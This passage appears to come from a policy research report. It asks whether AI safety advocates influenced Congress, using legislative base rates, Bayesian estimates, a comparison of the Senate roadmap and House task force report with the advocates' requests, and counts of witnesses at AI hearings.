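Digital-rights groups warned that the Take It Down Act's 48-hour rule would lead platforms to remove lawful posts. A similar objection has hindered KOSA, but this one persuaded almost nobody in Congress. Several large platforms supported the bill, Melania Trump campaigned for it, and it covered one kind of content that hardly anyone defends. It also left state laws mostly alone, so supporters avoided the fight over preemption.

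The law requiring the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok or have the app banned passed even faster. House members introduced it on 5 March 2024, and President Biden signed it on 24 April as part of a foreign-aid package. The 1998 children's privacy law, which also passed as part of a larger bill, took about three months. The TikTok law targeted a single foreign-owned company, while the 1998 law affected many websites but few people opposed what it required.

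The laws that passed quickly had narrow purposes and little organised opposition at home, and the two recent ones also had the president's support. Frontier bills that would require regular audits and let a regulator stop a model look more like the privacy bills. A bill that required only incident reports and had the leading companies' support would have better prospects, so using one base rate for every frontier proposal would be a mistake.

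### How often lobbying changes policy

A handful of well-known bills can't supply a reliable base rate, because people remember the dramatic ones. For *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) used a random sample. They drew organisations from federal lobbying reports, giving the most active ones a higher chance of selection, and asked a lobbyist at each for the most recent federal issue he or she had worked on. Between 1999 and 2002 they interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials about 98 issues, ranging from trade with China to the rate that Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, paid social workers in nursing homes.

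The researchers followed each issue for four years and recorded whether policy had changed:

| Outcome | After two years | After four years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 68 | 58 |
| Modest change | 13 | 13 |
| Significant change | 17 | 27 |

After four years, policy had changed on 40 of the 98 issues (41%), and significantly on 27 (28%). These figures are too high to use as a base rate for statutes because they include action by agencies and presidents. For instance, when Congress dropped a provision on generic AIDS drugs for Africa, President Clinton put it into effect by executive order. By the same standard, Biden's 2023 order on AI might have counted as a change until Trump revoked it. The study includes a similar reversal, in which George W. Bush's officials rescinded a limit on mining sites that Clinton's had imposed.

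Four years may also be too short. The Progressive Policy Institute suggested that the success rate might have passed 50% over a longer period. Long campaigns were normal, since lobbying on 62 of the issues began before the first two-year period and continued after it. Baumgartner and colleagues were less hopeful about the rest, because many of their issues were so marginal that nothing suggested Congress would ever take them up.

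The side that spent more on lobbying got what it wanted only 52% of the time on the 64 issues where the researchers could compare the sides. They argue that wealthy groups often face other wealthy groups and often have poor allies. They also caution that existing policy may already reflect earlier victories by the rich. In AI, existing policy imposes few federal duties, which suits many of the companies.

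The president's position mattered much more. On the 18 issues where the administration actively defended existing policy, significant change followed on one within two years and on three within four. On the 12 issues where it pushed for change, significant change followed on seven within two years and on eight within four. As in the AI case, the presidency changed parties in the middle of the study period. Trump has mostly opposed AI regulation since January 2025, so three in 18 (17%) is a better guide than 41% to the chance of a frontier law. That figure rests on very few cases, though, and Biden's administration was friendlier to regulation in the first 20 months.

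The same study is also relevant to the advocates' defensive work. In its statistical model, a side defending existing policy had an 88% chance of keeping it for two years when the administration wasn't pushing for change, and 29% when it was. Congress had passed no general override of state AI laws by early December 2026, despite the administration's efforts. Given those odds, this is more surprising than the lack of a frontier law. How much credit the safety advocates deserve is a separate question, because they had many allies.

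### What a missing statute tells us

These figures let us calculate how much the lack of a law should lower our estimate of the advocates' influence. Suppose a frontier AI law had a 15% chance of passing within four years if the advocates had real influence, and a 5% chance if they had none. Both assumed numbers are below the 17% from the lobbying study because that figure includes changes made without a statute, and the privacy and children's bills give no reason to assume higher ones.

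On these assumptions, the chance of no law is 85% with influence and 95% without it. Someone who thought in 2023 that the advocates were as likely as not to have real influence would now work out:

(0.50 × 0.85) ÷ (0.50 × 0.85 + 0.50 × 0.95) = 0.425 ÷ 0.900 = 47%

Four years without a law would move that person by about three percentage points. Other assumptions give other answers:

| Chance of no law with influence | Chance of no law without influence | Starting from 20% | Starting from 50% | Starting from 80% |
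| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 98% | 20% | 49% | 79% |
| 85% | 95% | 18% | 47% | 78% |
| 70% | 95% | 16% | 42% | 75% |
| 50% | 95% | 12% | 34% | 68% |

In every row, the starting opinion affects the result more than the lack of a law does. The lack of a law changes the result sharply only if influential advocates would have made a law quite likely. The odds that they were influential halve only in the last row, which assumes their influence gave Congress an even chance of passing a frontier law. Their influence would need to raise the chance of a law to about 68% to lower a 50% opinion to 25%. In the lobbying study, change happened on only eight of 12 issues even when the administration pushed for it.

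The study also offers a rough check on the assumed gap between 5% and 15%. Baumgartner and colleagues estimated that, with other factors held constant, a side seeking change had a 17% chance of getting some change within two years if its resources relative to its opponents were at the 20th percentile, and a 32% chance if they were at the 80th. If influence made the same difference, a two-year failure would lower a 50% belief that advocates have influence to 45%. After four years, they found no significant effect of resources for sides seeking change. If the same were true of influence, a failure over that period would be almost no evidence about whether advocates have it.

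The passage of a law would have been much stronger evidence about advocates' influence than the absence of one is. Under the first assumptions, a law was three times as likely if advocates had influence as if they did not, so its passage would have raised a 50% probability that they had influence to 75%.

The lack of a frontier AI law has almost no bearing on claims that advocates gained access to lawmakers or influenced bill text, since neither requires a law to pass. It matters mainly for the claim that advocates could get a law through Congress, at all or by 2026. Anyone who told donors in 2023 that a federal licensing law was probable within a few years should lower their confidence more than the first calculation suggests.

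The failure to pass a law can even be slight evidence of influence. Baumgartner and colleagues found that a strong push for change often provokes opponents to organise. If the advocates alarmed the industry enough to make a law less likely, the chance of no law might be 97% with influence and 95% without it. Someone who had put the probability of influence at 50% would then raise it to 50.5%. The change is trivial, but it shows that we can't tell from the lack of a law whether the advocates were ignored or were taken seriously by people who wanted to stop them.

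The stage at which a bill stopped is more informative than the fact that it failed. KOSA had 91 votes in the Senate and the 2022 privacy bill had 53 in committee, so in each case the remaining obstacle was a few people in senior positions. Counting only enacted laws puts both bills in the same category as one that never reached a markup.

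## Comparing advocates' requests with the Senate roadmap and the House task force report

The main documents where lawmakers could have adopted the advocates' ideas are the roadmap four senators published in May 2024 and the report a House task force published that December. Four safety advocates gave the senators written requests in the autumn of 2023, so we can compare what they asked for with what the senators recommended.

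### The nine Insight Forums

Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat and then the Senate majority leader, announced the AI Insight Forums in June 2023 because he thought committee hearings were not enough to deal with AI. He hosted them with Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. The first session, on 13 September, was general. Later sessions covered innovation, the workforce, high-impact uses such as lending and health care, elections, privacy and liability, transparency and copyright, AI risks, and national security. The last two took place on 6 December.

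The hosts moderated the sessions, inviting every senator but excluding the press and public. After the first session, some senators complained that they couldn't ask questions, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Taking Stock of the First AI Insight Forum*. Mike Capps, who runs the software company Howso and attended the seventh session, thought that closing it to the press and public helped. In *2023's most pleasant surprise* (Lazzaro, 2023), he recalled about 80 congressional staff taking notes and no senators performing for television.

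Lazzaro gives a total of 165 guests. The four hosts, who called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, listed 174 names in an appendix to the roadmap. The difference comes from the first seven forums, for which the appendix has nine more names than Miller (2023) counted in *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*. Five people appear on two of the appendix's lists, so it names 169 individuals.

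Sixteen of the 31 people listed for the first forum came from technology companies, counting Bill Gates, the former head of Microsoft. The others included union and civil-rights leaders, so Lazzaro is wrong to describe the guests as only powerful tech executives. By Miller's count, 13 of the 127 guests at the first seven forums came from unions. The national security forum was the most lopsided, with most of its 21 guests from the technology and defence industries, two from civil-liberties groups and one from a union.

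Only four of the 169 people (2.4%) were clearly safety advocates: Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. A generous count of seven (4.1%) would also include Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns on the harms of social media as well as AI, and Mackenzie Arnold of the Legal Priorities Project, a legal research group. The lists include nobody from the Center for AI Safety or the Center for AI Policy.

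### The forum on doomsday scenarios

Bengio, Russell and Bourgon attended the eighth forum, officially titled "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios", on the morning of 6 December. The other fourteen guests included Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, Aleksander Madry of OpenAI, Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who runs an investment fund for AI start-ups. Specialists in biosecurity and China, a union official and the head of the robot maker Boston Dynamics also attended. Miller reports that guests and congressional staff filled the room more than usual, but only two senators besides the hosts, Tammy Baldwin and Alex Padilla, came for any part of the discussion.

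In his opening remarks, Schumer recalled the letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development (*Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, 2023). Tegmark's institute had published the letter in March. This is fairly direct evidence that the advocates helped put the subject in front of senators, although Elon Musk and other technology executives had signed the letter too. Schumer also asked whether AI could make it easier to create a deadly new pathogen, and whether other countries would follow if the United States slowed down.

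He then gave each guest thirty seconds to state a "p(doom)" and a "p(hope)", the probabilities of a disastrous and a good outcome from artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Bourgon put his p(doom) in the double digits but told Miller that the exact figure didn't matter, because even the odds of Russian roulette would be unacceptable. Russell refused to answer, saying that the risk depends on what people decide to do, so it can't be forecast like the weather. He also told Miller that the guests who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in AI. Nobody has published the answers, so Russell's account is the only evidence for this.

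Not all the sceptics worked for AI companies. Hodan Omaar, an analyst at a technology policy think tank, compared AI doom with the fear that a particle accelerator might create a black hole. Her *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* urged policymakers to remain clear-eyed about grandiose claims. Janet Haven of the research group Data & Society argued that the best way to prevent future harm was to address the harm AI was already doing (Data & Society, 2023). The *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023) is blunter and refers to "vastly overhyped fears of catastrophe".

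In the *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023), Schumer listed four points he thought everyone could accept. Two were close to the advocates' position. He wanted guardrails to stop companies from racing to the bottom, including on long-term risks, and federal support for alignment research. He also thought competition among open-source developers could improve safety, while Bengio and Russell had warned that freely available models would make the risks worse. According to the Washington Examiner's *'Doomsday' artificial intelligence*, he told reporters afterwards that the panel had been calmer than some AI experts who had spoken publicly about the risk.

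### What the four advocates asked for

Fifteen of the seventeen guests at the eighth forum filed written statements, according to the U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*. Tegmark had filed his six weeks earlier at the second forum, which covered innovation.

All four advocates wanted developers to show that a powerful system was safe, instead of leaving the government to find the dangers. The *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) compared this with the rules for new drugs and asked for evidence before full training and before release. In the *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), Russell admitted that "safe" was too vague to be a legal requirement. He proposed starting with a few things a system must never do, such as copy itself, break into other computers or reveal classified information. Regulators would take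 any system that did one of these things off the market.

The advocates proposed different ways to enforce this. In the *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum* (2023), Tegmark asked for independent audits and a licence that regulators would refuse to any AI people couldn't control. He also wanted one federal authority for general-purpose AI. In the *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (2023), Bourgon called for a new office that could license frontier development. Until it existed, companies would test for dangerous capabilities and report the results to the new AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department, which could halt development in a national security emergency. Bengio wanted a one-way off-switch that a regulator could trigger.

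Three of the advocates also wanted the government to track AI hardware or frontier models. Tegmark asked for registration of large training runs and of large purchases or leases of computing power. Bourgon wanted a registry of advanced chips that recorded their location, owner and use. Bengio thought the government should track frontier models as it does uranium, and that a regulator should decide whether a company could release a powerful one openly.

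Tegmark and Bourgon both asked Congress to clarify when developers are liable for harm, and every statement except Russell's asked for public money for safety research. Bourgon also wanted a bigger budget for enforcing export controls on chips. Only Tegmark asked that developers keep reporting safety problems after release, as drug companies must.

Bourgon's largest request was for an international coalition whose members would commit not to build smarter-than-human AI until scientists broadly agreed it was safe. He described the domestic measures as stepping stones, so a senator could have adopted several of them and still been far from what Bourgon wanted.

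### The Senate roadmap

The four senators published their roadmap on 15 May 2024. Its best-known recommendation was that Congress raise funding for AI innovation outside defence to at least $32 billion a year as soon as possible, starting with emergency funding. That figure came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal advisory body that Eric Schmidt had chaired. Schmidt, a former head of Google, attended two of the forums.

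The table compares eight of the advocates' requests with the senators' wording. "Adopted" means the senators recommended roughly the same thing, and "softened" means they asked someone to study or consider it.

| Request | Statements making it (of 4) | What the senators wrote | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Licences, or a power to stop unsafe systems | 4 | Nothing | Absent |
| Proof or testing of safety before release | 4 | Committees should specify "what circumstances would warrant a requirement of pre-deployment evaluation" | Softened |
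| Continued reporting of safety problems | 1 | "Explore whether there is a need" for a centre where companies and government share information on AI risks | Softened |
| Liability for developers | 2 | "Consider whether there is a need for additional standards" | Softened |
| Registration of advanced chips or large training runs | 3 | Nothing | Absent |
| Money to enforce export controls | 1 | Funding for "necessary personnel and capabilities" at the export control agency | Adopted |
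| Federal money for safety research and testing | 3 | Funding for "testing and evaluation infrastructure" and the AI Safety Institute | Adopted |
| Limits on AGI until it can be made safe | 3 | Committees should "better define AGI" and assess its likelihood and risks | Softened |

Both of the adopted requests were for government spending. Nothing in the third column would require developers to do anything. The senators encouraged companies to test their models in detail and not to release any that fell short of "industry standards", but this was voluntary, and the phrase suggests the industry would write the standards.

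The advocates had more success with the description of the problem. The senators mentioned "potential doomsday scenarios" in their introduction and asked committees to consider rules based on what AI systems can do, covering both long-term and immediate risks. They also proposed a framework for deciding when an AI system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it, as it does nuclear weapons information. None of the four advocates had asked for this framework, so someone else was probably also pressing the senators on extreme risks, perhaps the national security specialists at the ninth forum.

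The senators addressed almost every recommendation on risk to "the relevant committees", which were free to ignore them. They said that AI didn't fall neatly within any one committee's jurisdiction and that they meant the forums to complement committee work, not replace it. Young said the group had accepted vagueness where it was needed to reach agreement, according to a Washington Post report cited by the IAPP, an association for privacy professionals. The IAPP also counted 32 uses of the word "legislation" in the roadmap but found that the senators rarely called for guardrails explicitly.

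### The House task force report

Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, set up the House task force in February 2024 with 24 members, half from each party (DLA Piper, *House AI Task Force unveils report with focus on sectoral regulatory framework*, 2024). Jay Obernolte chaired it, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was co-chair. Members met more than 100 experts (Claims Journal, *US House Task Force Releases 'Blueprint' for Federal AI Responsibility*, 2024). On 17 December they published a 15-chapter report with 66 findings and 89 recommendations, according to *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024), though the law firm Steptoe counts 85 recommendations.

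The task force based its recommendations on seven principles. One was to regulate AI sector by sector, through the agencies that already oversee fields such as banking and medicine. Another was to proceed in small steps, because members didn't expect any single law to settle a subject changing so quickly.

The House report had no separate chapter on catastrophic risk. It discussed the subject mainly in the chapter on whether developers should release their models openly, where members found little evidence at the time for restricting open models. They recommended that the government evaluate chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats in light of what AI can do, and keep monitoring the risks of open models. They also wanted Congress to exercise "robust oversight" of the Pentagon's policies on autonomous weapons, according to The Washington Times (2024), but that concerns military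 use of AI, not whether developers could lose control of it.

Of the eight requests in the table, the House report came closest to the one for testing and research, though members had specific threats in mind rather than loss of control. They proposed no licences, and they preferred to regulate by sector, which conflicted with Tegmark's request for a single federal authority. His institute had argued six months earlier that sector rules can't cover a general-purpose model, because schools, hospitals and armed forces may all use the same one and no agency would clearly be in charge.

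The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, was much happier with the House task force report. It praised the findings because they "closely align" with its own call for a sector-specific approach (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2024). If a match with a group's requests proved influence, the Chamber would have a stronger claim to have shaped the report than any safety group. But it probably doesn't deserve full credit, because most members of Congress sit on committees that oversee particular sectors and so had their own reasons to prefer that approach.

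### How people responded to the roadmap

The Future of Life Institute welcomed the Senate roadmap but wanted Congress to act faster. In the *FLI Statement on Senate AI Roadmap* (Tegmark, 2024), published the next day, Tegmark was pleased that the senators had recognised the risks from AGI. A month later the institute published a detailed response, *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (Future of Life Institute, 2024). The institute worried that leaving so much to committees would delay legislation until it was too late, especially with an election in November.

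The institute then rewrote the senators' suggestions as duties. For instance, it wanted Congress to create the information-sharing centre and require developers to give the centre documentation on how they built and deployed their models. Any model that crossed one of several thresholds, such as 10^25 computing operations in training or 100 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), would need an independent audit and a licence. Developers of the most advanced models would face strict liability, which means they would have to pay for harm their models caused even if they had taken reasonable care.

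Most civil-society groups were far more critical. Tech Policy Press described their reactions as almost uniformly negative, while at least one company promised to help carry out the roadmap. The privacy group EPIC complained that the senators had ignored the well-documented harms that AI was already causing. On 20 May, EPIC and 52 other organisations and advocates published a rival report, *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat* (EPIC, 2024; Friends of the Earth, 2024). They warned that a process with "industry in the driver's seat" was bound to fail the public (Axios, 2024).

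The guest lists support part of this complaint, since many company executives attended the first forum. But civil-rights and consumer groups had many more seats over the nine sessions than safety advocates did. The president of Color of Change, a racial justice group, attended the sixth forum, and the group still contributed to the rival report, so an invitation is poor evidence of influence for any of these groups. Despite the safety advocates' fewer seats, the senators gave their main concern a whole session, and some of the other groups thought this attention was misplaced.

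The senators said in their defence that they had never intended to write a bill. According to Lawfare, Schumer said the roadmap was meant to inform committees, which he hoped would produce bipartisan legislation that could pass before the end of 2024. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, worried that the senators had neglected important public interest values but thought the forums had helped educate them.

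Another argument for the documents is that they kept AI policy from becoming partisan. Two Republican senators signed a roadmap that treated AGI as a risk worth studying, and twelve House Republicans worked on a report that called for some guardrails. Even the Future of Life Institute called the roadmap a significant achievement in bipartisan consensus. But members of both parties can easily agree on a text that commits them to nothing. Because the documents are vague, it is hard to know whether the consensus would have survived a vote on licences or mandatory audits.

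### What happened to the recommendations

The day before the last two forums, Axios (2023) reported that industry figures and policymakers hoped the sessions would lead to significant legislative groundwork in 2024. The 118th Congress did not pass a frontier AI law or approve the emergency AI funding the senators had proposed. Republicans then took control of the Senate, so Schumer no longer controlled its agenda.

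Bloomberg Government's *AI Innovation, Guardrails Outlined in Bipartisan House Roadmap* (2024) noted that the House report appeared in the last days of the same Congress, as Republicans prepared to take full control in Washington. Quick action was unlikely, according to NOTUS's *The Long-Awaited House AI Report Has Lots of Recommendations*, and Obernolte didn't know whether the task force would continue.

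The clearest legislative success was the Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025. It deals with intimate images shared without consent, not catastrophic risk. The senators had supported legislation on such images. The DEFIANCE Act, a related bill that would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue, passed the Senate on 13 January 2026, according to Steptoe's tracker of AI bills. The senators had also called for a comprehensive privacy law, which Congress has still not passed.

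The two requests that the senators had adopted had different outcomes. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it a mission closer to the new administration's priorities. Export controls on chips kept their support in Congress, and members were still negotiating over them in the defence bill in December 2026.

The senators had also asked committees to work out when, if ever, the government should restrict exports of powerful AI systems themselves. Without waiting for an answer, the Trump administration imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then lifted them by early July 2026 after a standoff with the company, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

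The best evidence that the House report had an effect is that Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, nineteen months after the report came out. But the task force had proposed neither of the bill's main duties, audits and incident reports. Obernolte may have changed his mind gradually through the task force's work, or he may have been reacting to that summer's incidents at AI companies and the pressure to override state laws. We can't determine which from the report's text.

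### Where the table could mislead

The table shows whether advocates and senators wanted similar things, but adoption also requires that other groups weren't already asking for them. Many were:

- Sam Altman of OpenAI had proposed licences to the Senate in May 2023, so the advocates couldn't have claimed sole credit even if the senators had adopted them.
- Guests at the fourth forum wanted companies to test high-impact systems before deployment, mainly to find violations of civil rights.
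- The sixth forum was partly about liability, and its guests included the president of the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers.
- China hawks had long wanted better enforcement of export controls.
- The Biden administration had created the AI Safety Institute and naturally wanted money for it.

The passage on AGI is therefore the strongest evidence that the advocates had influence. Suppose there was a 60% chance that the senators would include it if the advocates had influenced them, and a 30% chance if they hadn't. The 30% can't be much lower, because OpenAI and Anthropic were openly trying to build AGI and both had people at the eighth forum. On these guesses, the passage is twice as likely with influence as without it, so it would raise a 50% estimate that the advocates had influence to 67%. For the AI Safety Institute's funding, the chances might be 90% and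 80%, which would raise the same estimate only to 53%.

Schumer already had "guarding against doomsday scenarios" on his list of topics in June 2023, months before any of the four advocates filed a statement for a forum, so their statements can't explain why senators discussed the subject at all. The March pause letter and the May extinction statement could explain it, but AI company executives signed both.

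Advocates can also adopt ideas from senators. None of the four statements from 2023 mentions an information-sharing centre. The senators suggested one in May 2024, and a month later the Future of Life Institute asked Congress to create it. If a later bill includes such a centre, someone who compares the bill only with the institute's paper will wrongly credit the institute with the idea.

The totals depend on how we divide the requests. If we counted licences, an off-switch and a central regulator separately, four of ten requests would be absent instead of two of eight. "Softened" is also a generous label, since asking a committee to consider an idea can be a polite way of rejecting it.

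The comparison could also understate the advocates' influence, because it covers only four people who filed public statements. The Center for AI Policy and others were meeting congressional staff throughout this period, and a staff member could have used their ideas without leaving any trace in the published text. Drafts of the roadmap from before and after the eighth forum, on 6 December 2023, would help show whether the advocates had influence. If the AGI passage first appeared after the forum, that would suggest they did, though Kaplan and Madry also attended.

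## Counting safety-affiliated witnesses at hearings

Unlike closed forums and staff meetings, hearings leave a public record of who spoke and usually of what they asked for. We can therefore count how often committees heard from safety advocates and from companies. The counts depend heavily on which hearings we include and whom we call a safety advocate.

### How to count witnesses

A careful count has six steps:

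1. List every AI hearing in both chambers for the years in question. Decide in advance whether AI has to be in the title or only the main subject, because committees also discuss AI at hearings on health, defence and trade.
2. Record each appearance separately, since one person may testify several times. One analyst from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, testified at three House hearings on AI within three months in 2025.
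3. Write down each witness's employer on the day, and put earlier employers in a separate column.
4. Classify witnesses by main concern, using their written testimony. Keep safety advocates apart from company staff, other academics, civil-rights groups, China hawks and officials. Two people should do this separately and then compare results.
5. Note which party invited each witness.
6. Divide each group's appearances by all AI witnesses that year, since a busy year raises every group's total.

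For the fifth step, official records sometimes show who invited a witness. The House record of one hearing in the 118th Congress lists Rumman Chowdhury, a Harvard fellow, as the "Minority Witness", so the Democrats invited her. An invitation from the chair is stronger evidence of influence, because only the chair can schedule a markup.

### Whom committees usually invite

For *How Are Politicians Informed?*, Ban, Park and You collected 755,540 witnesses from 74,082 hearings between 1960 and 2018 and sorted them into 18 kinds of affiliation. Federal officials made up 25%. Companies, trade associations and farm groups together made up 17%, and think tanks and universities 8%.

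The chair has the final say over who testifies, but since 1970 the minority has had the right to call its own witnesses on at least one day of a hearing. Committees invite more people from think tanks, universities and federal agencies when a hearing isn't about a particular bill, and more from trade associations, unions and membership groups when it is. The researchers think this is because chairs without a bill are still learning about the subject, while chairs with one want to build a case for it and find out who will object.

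This, like the newness of the issue, may have helped Bengio and Russell get invited in July 2023. It also suggests that safety groups will find invitations harder to get as bills advance, since few represent a large membership or an affected industry.

Committees also invite more federal officials when the president's party controls them, and more academics and think tanks when it doesn't. Ban, Park and You's *Hearings on the Hill* argues that party leaders and interest groups can use witness selection to control the information Congress receives.

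Congress also has less in-house technical help than it once did. In 1995 the new Republican majority abolished the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised members on new technologies. The committees that had relied most on Congress's own experts then invited far fewer technical and scientific witnesses, so they didn't replace the lost expertise with outside witnesses.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from a university institute that tracks AI, counts 18 witnesses at AI hearings in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. It also gives the share from each sector:

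| Sector | 118th Congress (2023–24) | 119th Congress (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Industry | 27% | 37% |
| Academia | 25% | 15% |
| Government | 15% | 10% |
| Other, including nonprofits | 33% | 38% |

The drop in academics fits the finding about party control, since the House majority faced a president of the other party in 2023 and 2024 but not in 2025. The drop in government witnesses doesn't fit, because a Republican Congress should have called more witnesses from a Republican administration. Industry's share in 2025 was more than twice the 17% for business in the long-run data, though the two studies define their categories differently.

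These shares don't measure the number of safety advocates. Russell would be counted under academia, and a safety nonprofit under "other", alongside civil-rights groups and trade bodies with quite different aims. The figures do suggest that the academic route to testifying, which Bengio and Russell both used, narrowed after 2024.

### Leach's study of six Senate hearings

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examined the "Oversight of AI" series of a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal. The six hearings in 2023 and 2024 had 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach made a table of the witnesses and their affiliations, then marked passages of one to six lines in the testimony and grouped them into themes.

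Leach found that senators took up three ideas from industry witnesses. The first was that AI will bring enormous benefits. The second was that nobody can stop it, as when Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, said the genie was out of the bottle. The third, which Leach calls AI nationalism, was that American companies are building a technology that upholds the country's values and that heavy regulation would be foreign to those values.

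Leach also argues that senators dropped the qualifications witnesses had attached to their claims. Altman told the first hearing that AI might one day help cure cancer but that OpenAI's systems couldn't yet. At the next hearing, Blumenthal mentioned curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

The claim that industry dominated the hearings is weaker than it sounds. Leach writes that participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry" and in one place gives industry "ten of sixteen". But the paper's own appendix lists 21 witnesses, and no combination of whole hearings adds up to 16. We can get very different shares from that appendix:

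| Who counts as industry | Witnesses | Share of 21 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People coded only as technology industry | 8 | 38% |
| Plus people coded as partly industry | 11 | 52% |
| Plus people coded as formerly industry | 13 | 62% |

Bengio is coded as partly industry, although he appeared for a research institute in Quebec and the University of Montreal. Helen Toner and William Saunders, who criticized OpenAI, are coded as formerly industry. The broader definitions therefore count some of the witnesses most worried about catastrophe as industry. The eight people in the first row didn't all have the same interests, since three ran small firms that work on AI-generated voices and deepfakes.

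Leach looked for ideas about technological progress and industry's view of the public interest, and didn't measure how often each idea came up or how often senators resisted it. The study describes Altman and Blumenthal as unwilling to consider regulation that would slow AI or limit the companies' power. But Altman had asked for a licensing agency, and Blumenthal proposed one that September.

The study portrays safety advocates as less opposed to the industry than they might expect. Leach treats Russell's estimate that AGI could be worth at least $14 quadrillion as an example of hype. But Russell described that value as "a huge magnet" pulling developers forward, which can also be read as a warning about why companies won't stop on their own. Leach's broader point is still somewhat persuasive, since a senator could easily have remembered only the number.

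### What the main witnesses asked for

At the first hearing, on 16 May 2023, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the witnesses which reforms they would make. Altman wanted an agency to license the most capable models, safety standards that included tests for self-replication, and independent audits. Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor and frequent industry critic, wanted a safety review before wide release, like the one for new drugs, an agency to monitor AI, and money for research. Senators therefore heard most of what safety advocates later proposed from a company chief and an academic, before any clear safety advocate had testified in the series.

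Altman also had access that a witness count would miss. In the AI Now Institute's *Congress Is Racing to Regulate AI*, Sarah West, who runs the research group, attributes the hearing's friendly tone to events such as his private dinner with lawmakers.

On 25 July, Amodei asked senators to secure the supply chain for AI, require testing and audits of powerful new models, and fund better ways to measure what models can do. Bengio wanted national and international rules and much more safety research. Russell wanted a regulator, a right for people to know when they are dealing with a machine, and a requirement that systems be taken off the market if they break certain rules. Bengio and Russell had both signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause, but Blumenthal said of the pause at the hearing, "I don't think it's going to happen".

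On 8 September, Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, published a framework for legislation that included licences from an independent body, audits and a right to be told when one is dealing with AI. All three match requests the advocates had made six weeks earlier. But Altman had asked for licences and audits at a hearing in May, where IBM's witness also said people should know when they are dealing with AI. The match is therefore weak evidence that the advocates influenced the framework.

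Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, put statements by witnesses and members of Congress side by side. The framework that Mitt Romney and three other senators published in 2024 is closer to Amodei's testimony than to Bengio's. It was about adversaries using AI to develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. Amodei had stressed biological weapons, while Bengio had warned about a system that humans lose control of. But national security officials had raised worries similar to Amodei's. Wasil and Durgin looked only for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so their collection can't show how common such views were.

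The last hearing in the series, in September 2024, had no current employee of a leading AI developer on the panel. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, Blumenthal recalled the earlier industry witnesses and praised the new ones as "experts of conscience and conviction". Saunders, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, asked Congress to protect employees who warn about dangers. Toner, a former OpenAI board member, asked for transparency rules, outside audits and whistleblower protection. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced a bill to protect AI whistleblowers. He had already written to OpenAI in August 2024 about its restrictions on employees, so the testimony can't have started his interest. Revelations that summer by former employees, some of them safety advocates, are a better explanation.

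In June 2025 the House committee on competition with China heard from Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a group that lobbies on superintelligence, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Beall said the United States was in two races with China, one for commercial and military advantage and the other to superintelligence, a race nobody could win. He recommended protecting American technology, speeding up its adoption and opening a narrow dialogue about superintelligence with Beijing, which might lead to a verifiable treaty. Clark wanted stronger export controls on chips and more government capacity to test models.

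Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, announced at the hearing that he was working on an AGI Safety Act. He must have had the idea before Beall spoke. We can't tell from the hearing record whether Beall's group or another had already met his staff.

Most of the main hearings of late 2025 were about other subjects. In September a Senate Commerce subcommittee questioned Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, about the administration's AI plan, according to the U.S. Senate record. JD Supra's *AI Trends for 2026* describes Senate and House hearings on the harm that chatbots do to children. Parents of teenagers who had died testified at the Senate hearing, much as parents had campaigned for the Kids Online Safety Act. In December a House subcommittee examined the risks of combining AI with biology, which overlap with the advocates' concerns but also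 belong to the older field of biosecurity.

In 2025, some witnesses also brought up AGI to argue for going faster, not for restraint. At a Senate hearing on AI in defence led by Mike Rounds, one of the hosts of the private forums, witnesses compared the race for AGI to the nuclear arms race. JD Supra's *AI Updates* summarised the message as "innovate or face an existential threat". Someone searching transcripts for "existential" would wrongly count that hearing as a success for the safety advocates.

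### A small count by year

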